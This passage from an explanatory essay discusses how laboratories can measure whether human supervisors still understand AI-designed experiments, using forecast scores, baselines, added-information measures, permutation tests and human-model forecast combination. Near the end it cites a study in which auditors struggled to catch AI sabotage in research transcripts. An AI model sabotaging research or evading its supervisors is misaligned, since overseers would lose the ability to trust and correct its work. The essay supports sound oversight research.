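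The AI may have found the mechanism, or it may have found a base rate or a surface pattern. Its lead therefore doesn't show that it understands the system or that the supervisor doesn't. Even on Barman and colleagues' account, which judges understanding by performance, a better score for the AI doesn't reduce what the supervisor understands. If a supervisor correctly forecasts 17 of 20 unfamiliar changes without help, that score is just as hard to reach by relying on surface patterns whether the AI got 15 right or all 20.

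The laboratory can learn more by checking which changes the supervisor predicts less accurately than the AI. If the AI's lead comes mostly from familiar changes, for which past results are a good guide, the supervisor may only remember those results less well. A similar lead on unfamiliar changes with large, repeatable effects would be better evidence that the supervisor has misunderstood the design.

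## How to score a supervisor when the AI predicts better

Suppose a supervisor correctly predicts 65% of the results on a set of questions with two possible answers, and the AI that designed the experiments predicts 80%. Someone who favors the understanding test can call 65% a good score because guessing would earn 50%. Someone who doubts the test can reply that the supervisor is 15 percentage points behind the AI being supervised. The two people are comparing the same score with different standards. There are at least four possible standards, and each measures something different.

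| Standard | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Chance or the base rate | Whether the supervisor knows anything that helps to predict the results |
| The supervisor's own earlier scores | Whether that knowledge has grown or shrunk |
| The AI's score | Whose forecasts a laboratory should follow if it can follow only one |
| Added information | What the supervisor's forecasts contribute once the AI's forecasts are known |

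### Chance and the base rate

Chance is the right baseline only if both outcomes are equally common. Otherwise, the supervisor has to beat the rule of always forecasting the more common outcome.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of information V in a way that covers both cases:

value of V = R(V) − R(∅).

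R(V) is the best average payoff someone can get by using V, and R(∅) is the best average payoff from a fixed choice without it. In their example, a person loses 100 if it rains and they have no umbrella, and 50 if they carry one and it doesn't rain. If it rains on 30% of days (an invented figure), never carrying an umbrella loses 30 a day on average and always carrying one loses 35. A weather forecast is worth something only if it brings the average loss below 30.

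A score above the baseline shows that the supervisor knows something useful. A score at the baseline is harder to interpret, because the questions may be impossible for anyone to answer. The experts Wen and colleagues recruited were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs. If people who understand a subject do no better than chance on a set of questions, their scores won't distinguish them from people who don't understand it.

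Questions that are only slightly predictable can work, but the test needs a lot of them. Under the normal approximation that NIST's *Sample sizes required* uses for testing a proportion, the number of questions needed to tell an accuracy of p from 50% is about

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 190 two-way questions, 70% from 50% about 47, and 80% from 50% about 20.

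Choosing better questions is therefore much cheaper than asking more of them. In an invented example, a quarter of the questions are predictable for someone who understands the system, and the rest depend on noise. A supervisor who gets 90% of the predictable questions right and guesses the rest will score

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%.

If the laboratory can raise the share of predictable questions to half, the same supervisor will score 70%, and the test will need 47 questions instead of 190. If the laboratory could pick out the predictable questions perfectly, about a dozen would be enough.

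Experts' ratings of predictability could help in choosing the questions, because experts in the study by Sehwag and colleagues were right far more often on the questions they rated most predictable than on those they rated least predictable. The raters should know the system but not take the test, since a supervisor who chose the questions could choose easy ones. The raters should rate the questions before anyone knows the results.

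A predictable question can still be useless if people who don't understand the system also get it right. A laboratory could try the questions on two groups, one that has studied the code and one that has read only a summary, and keep the questions that the first group answers better. It would then need to test those questions on new people, because the first group will have done better on some of them by chance.

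### The supervisor's own earlier scores

In another invented example, a supervisor scores 65% in spring and the AI scores 60%. The table shows two ways the supervisor could have fallen behind by autumn.

| | Supervisor, spring to autumn | AI, spring to autumn | Supervisor's lead, spring to autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improves | 65% to 65% | 60% to 80% | +5 to −15 points |
| The supervisor gets worse | 65% to 54% | 60% to 60% | +5 to −6 points |

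The lead changes by 20 points when the AI improves and by 11 when the supervisor's score falls from 65% to 54%. Only the second change suggests that the supervisor has lost understanding, but a laboratory that tracked the lead alone would worry more about the first, when the supervisor hasn't changed.

Even the fall to 54% may have happened because the questions got harder. As a system matures, the changes with large effects may run out, and the remaining effects may be too small to predict. The fall is evidence of lost understanding only if the autumn questions were as easy as the spring ones.

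The laboratory can hold difficulty fixed by continuing to ask about an older system. It would keep a frozen copy of the spring system and a pool of changes to it whose results the supervisor has never seen. The supervisor would predict the results of a random half of these changes in spring and the other half in autumn, along with answering questions on the current system. The random split makes the two halves equally difficult on average, and the supervisor can't succeed by remembering earlier answers because each half contains different changes.

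If the score on the old system stays at 65% while the score on the current one falls to 54%, the supervisor hasn't lost the ability to forecast. Either the new experiments are harder to predict or the supervisor hasn't kept up with the new design. One way to tell is to give the same questions to colleagues who have studied the new design. If they score well, the supervisor has probably fallen behind.

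If both scores fall to 54%, the supervisor is more likely to have lost understanding, although they may also have put less effort into the second test. If only the score on the old system falls, the supervisor may just have forgotten details that no longer matter.

The laboratory could also have one unchanged version of an AI model answer both sets of questions. Similar scores on both sets would suggest that they are about equally hard for models. The scores would be less reliable evidence of how hard the questions are for people, since models and experts tend to find different questions hard.

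Changes over time are also difficult to measure. A laboratory would need about 310 questions on each occasion to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 54%. With 50 questions each time, the margin of error on the change is about 19 points, so an 11-point fall could easily be chance. Laboratories could combine the results of several supervisors, but they would then learn only about the group.

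### The AI's score

If a laboratory can follow only one forecaster, it can choose by comparing total scores. But the AI's score is a bad pass mark for a supervisor's understanding. A supervisor who passed could fail the next day because a better model had been released, and one who knew very little could pass if the AI was poor at forecasting.

Total scores also can't show whether the laboratory would lose anything by ignoring the less accurate forecaster. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why with a simple model in which the outcome Y depends on two things:

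Y = X + U + noise.

The algorithm has access only to X, while the expert also observes U. The expert considers only whether X and U are positive or negative, not how large they are, and adds some noise. The algorithm can then be much more accurate than the expert, even though the expert's forecast contains information about U that no algorithm could get from X.

For a supervisor, X might be the code and the experiment logs, and U might be a colleague's remark that half of a dataset has the wrong labels. The supervisor could predict most experiments less accurately than the AI and still be the only one to expect a failure on that dataset.

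### Added information

Added information is what a person's forecast contributes once the AI's forecast is known. In an invented example, the AI is right on 80% of two-way questions and the supervisor on 65%. The example assumes that their errors are independent, so the supervisor is right 65% of the time whether or not the AI is. For 100 questions, the results would be as follows.

| | Questions | AI right | AI wrong | AI's accuracy |
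|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and AI agree | 59 | 52 | 7 | 88% |
| Supervisor and AI disagree | 41 | 28 | 13 | 68% |

The laboratory should still follow the AI on every question, because the AI is more likely to be right even when the supervisor disagrees. The supervisor's forecasts don't raise accuracy above 80%, but they show which of the AI's answers are doubtful. If the laboratory can check 41 of the 100 answers, checking the ones where the supervisor disagrees with the AI will find 13 of the AI's 20 mistakes, compared with about eight if it checks 41 at random.

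*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes a forecast's standalone value from its marginal value, which is what it adds to the information someone already has. The marginal value can be larger if two forecasts together justify a decision that neither would justify alone. Suppose the laboratory skips an experiment only when it is at least 85% sure of the result. Neither the AI's 80% nor the supervisor's 65% is enough. When their forecasts agree, the probability that they are right rises to 88%, so the laboratory can skip the 59 of the 100 experiments on which they agree.

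All of this depends on the supervisor forecasting independently. A supervisor who copies the AI raises their own score from 65% to 80%, but the copied forecasts add nothing, because the two agree on every question and the AI is still right on 80% of them.

Partial copying is harder to notice. A supervisor who copies half of the AI's answers and guesses the rest will score

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%,

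the same as the supervisor who forecasts independently. But agreement with this supervisor is no longer informative, because the AI is right 80% of the time whether they agree or not.

Guo and colleagues measure added information by changing the baseline in their formula. Applied to a supervisor, it becomes

added information = R(AI's and supervisor's forecasts) − R(AI's forecasts alone).

The payoff can be any suitable measure of forecast quality, such as the Brier score, where lower is better. The table assumes that the laboratory turns the available forecasts into the correct probabilities. An AI that is right 80% of the time then has a Brier score of 0.160 by itself.

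| Supervisor in the invented example | Supervisor's accuracy | Brier score with both forecasts | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts independently | 65% | 0.1505 | 0.0095 |
| Copies half of the AI's answers and guesses the rest | 65% | 0.160 | 0 |
| Copies every answer | 80% | 0.160 | 0 |

If the laboratory had no AI, the independent supervisor's forecasts would lower the Brier score by 0.0225, from 0.25 to 0.2275. Once the AI's forecasts are known, adding the supervisor's lowers the score by less than half as much.

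Added information also shrinks as the AI improves, even when the supervisor's answers stay the same. With the same supervisor and independent errors, added information is about 0.021 when the AI is right 60% of the time, 0.0095 at 80% and 0.0009 at 95%. So a fall in added information is no better evidence of lost understanding than a widening gap between the supervisor's score and the AI's.

High added information doesn't prove understanding either. The supervisor who heard about the wrong labels adds information without knowing how the AI's design works. A supervisor who worked through the design correctly and reached the same forecasts as the AI for the same reasons would add none. Added information measures whether a laboratory gains by asking the person, which matters for supervision but isn't the same as understanding.

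### Testing whether a person adds anything

Alur and colleagues devised a way to test whether a person's forecasts add information to an algorithm's, without needing a model of how the person thinks. To test a supervisor, a computer pairs experiments for which the AI gave nearly the same forecast. It then swaps the supervisor's two forecasts in each pair with a probability of one half, scores the whole set again, and repeats the swapping and scoring many times. If the supervisor's forecasts add nothing to the AI's, the swapped versions should score about as well as the original. The share of swapped versions that score at least as well is approximately the p-value.

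Swapping the supervisor's two forecasts within a pair changes the score only if both the forecasts and the results differ. For example, the AI might give each of two changes an 80% chance of helping, while the supervisor expects only one of them to help. If that one helps and the other doesn't, swapping the supervisor's forecasts makes the score worse. In an invented set of 12 such pairs, the supervisor gives the higher forecast to the change that helped in ten. Random swapping would do at least as well about 2% of the time, so the supervisor probably has some information that the AI's forecasts lack.

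Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency-room decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A common risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the test gave strong evidence that the physicians were using information the score lacked. The score's higher accuracy was therefore not enough reason to ignore the physicians, though this doesn't guarantee that a hospital could combine the two successfully.

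If the AI is right 80% of the time and the supervisor 65%, as in the invented example, a laboratory would need about 135 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that the AI is right more often when the supervisor agrees with it. It would need only about 85 to show that the supervisor does better than guessing.

### Combining human and model forecasts on BrainBench

Yáñez and colleagues, who include several of the BrainBench researchers, tested whether neuroscientists could improve the forecasts of models that predicted better than they did. They used the 100 BrainBench items that GPT-4 had written and 503 answers from the 171 experts in the original study. The models were three chat versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

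They combined the forecasts with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur. For one human and one model, the probability that the first abstract is the real one is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_H · x_H + β_M · x_M))).

Each x is positive if that forecaster chose the first abstract and negative if they chose the second, and its size is their confidence. The experts rated their confidence on a slider, and the models' confidence was the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts. The regression fits the weights β to past answers, so a forecaster whose confident answers are usually right gets a large weight. To keep the test fair, Yáñez and colleagues left out one item, fitted the weights to the other 99, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every item.

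The invented example shows why confidence matters. Logistic regression adds up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. An AI that is 80% sure contributes 1.39, and a supervisor who is 65% sure of the opposite answer subtracts 0.62. That leaves 0.77, which corresponds to the 68% in the table of agreements and disagreements. If the AI is only 60% sure, it contributes 0.41, and the supervisor's answer is more likely to be right, with a probability of 55%. If the AI and the supervisor each had a fixed weight on every question, however confident they were, the AI would always outweigh the supervisor, and the team could never be more accurate than the AI alone.

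Yáñez and colleagues formed all seven possible teams from three models, and adding a human improved every one. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the choices, teams with a human were no longer reliably better than model-only teams (p = 0.36). The experts' confidence was most useful when it was high. They were right about 70% of the time overall on these items, but 63.2% of the time when their confidence was in the lowest third of the scale, 66.5% in the middle third and 81.9% in the highest.

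Confidence was less important in a second task, in which people and five image-recognition programs sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories. Adding a human improved the teams whether or not the method used confidence. A laboratory should still ask its supervisors how confident they are in each forecast, but it can't assume that the answers will always help.

The BrainBench result is encouraging but limited. The reported significance for adding a human (p < 0.0001) was calculated as if the teams were separate observations, although they overlap and answered the same 100 questions. The same human answers went into every team, so seven improvements out of seven are much weaker evidence than seven separate experiments. The regression treated the 171 experts as one teammate, so it shows that a typical neuroscientist's answer adds something, but not that any particular person's does.

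The models were also weaker than those a supervisor would face now. In their 2025 study in *Patterns*, Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models on BrainBench, and used the GPT-4 items because the gap between models and people was smaller on them. They point out that a teammate who is never wrong doesn't need a team. The title of the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* suggests a more general rule than results from these models can support.

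### Recording forecasts before and after AI help

A laboratory can measure what a supervisor's forecast adds to the AI's only if the supervisor records it before seeing the AI's. Afterwards, nobody can separate what the supervisor already knew from what came from the AI. The neuroscientists in the BrainBench study met this condition because they answered without seeing the models' choices.

The supervisor should forecast from the code and the planned measurement alone, without seeing the AI's numerical forecast or its explanation of the change, because the explanation can also reveal the expected result. The AI shouldn't receive the supervisor's forecast either, because it could use the supervisor's information in its own forecast, and the supervisor would then seem to have added nothing.

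A second forecast, made after seeing the AI's, measures how well the supervisor uses the AI's help. In the invented example, the two disagree on 41 of 100 questions, and the AI is right on 28 of these. A supervisor who never changes an answer scores 65%, one who always adopts the AI's answer scores 80%, and one who always knew which of the two was right would score 93%. A supervisor who switches on 24 of the 28 questions where the AI is right, and on only four of the 13 where it is wrong, scores 85%. An assisted score above 80% is evidence that the supervisor can recognise some of the AI's mistakes. The laboratory needs the first forecasts to tell whether a score of exactly 80% came only from copying the AI.

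Published results suggest that people often use an AI's forecasts poorly. Guo and colleagues reanalysed judgments by 5,524 people who had tried to tell fake videos from real ones. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about which videos were fake, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. Their judgments with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so people failed to use much of the information in its predictions. In the study of anger at work, people who could consult a GPT-4 chatbot forecast less accurately than GPT-4 did alone.

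The assisted score also depends on the AI and on how it presents its forecasts. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. They compared two AI models that were about equally accurate. One used two features of each house that participants had seen only under meaningless labels, so it had more to add to what they knew. Participants' average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with this model and 6.0 with the other. When the display also highlighted where the AI was using information that people tended to miss, the error fell by 6.9 points with this model and 5.3 with the other. Supervisors' assisted scores are therefore comparable only if they all used the same AI and received its forecasts in the same form.

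### Outside experts and supervisors

Most published comparisons, including those by Luo and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Sehwag and colleagues, tested outside experts instead of supervisors. The only exception seems to be *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026). In that study, researchers, including the one who ran the experiments, predicted the results of six AI safety experiments poorly, and so did ten AI models.

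Supervisors could add more or less information than outside experts. They know about failed runs, faulty data and informal conversations that may never reach the AI's records. But they read the AI's reports every day, so they may come to expect whatever the AI predicts, even when they forecast without its help. A laboratory could test for this by comparing supervisors with equally experienced colleagues who haven't read the reports. If the supervisors tended to share the AI's mistakes and their colleagues didn't, the supervisors' agreement with the AI would be weaker evidence that the AI was right.
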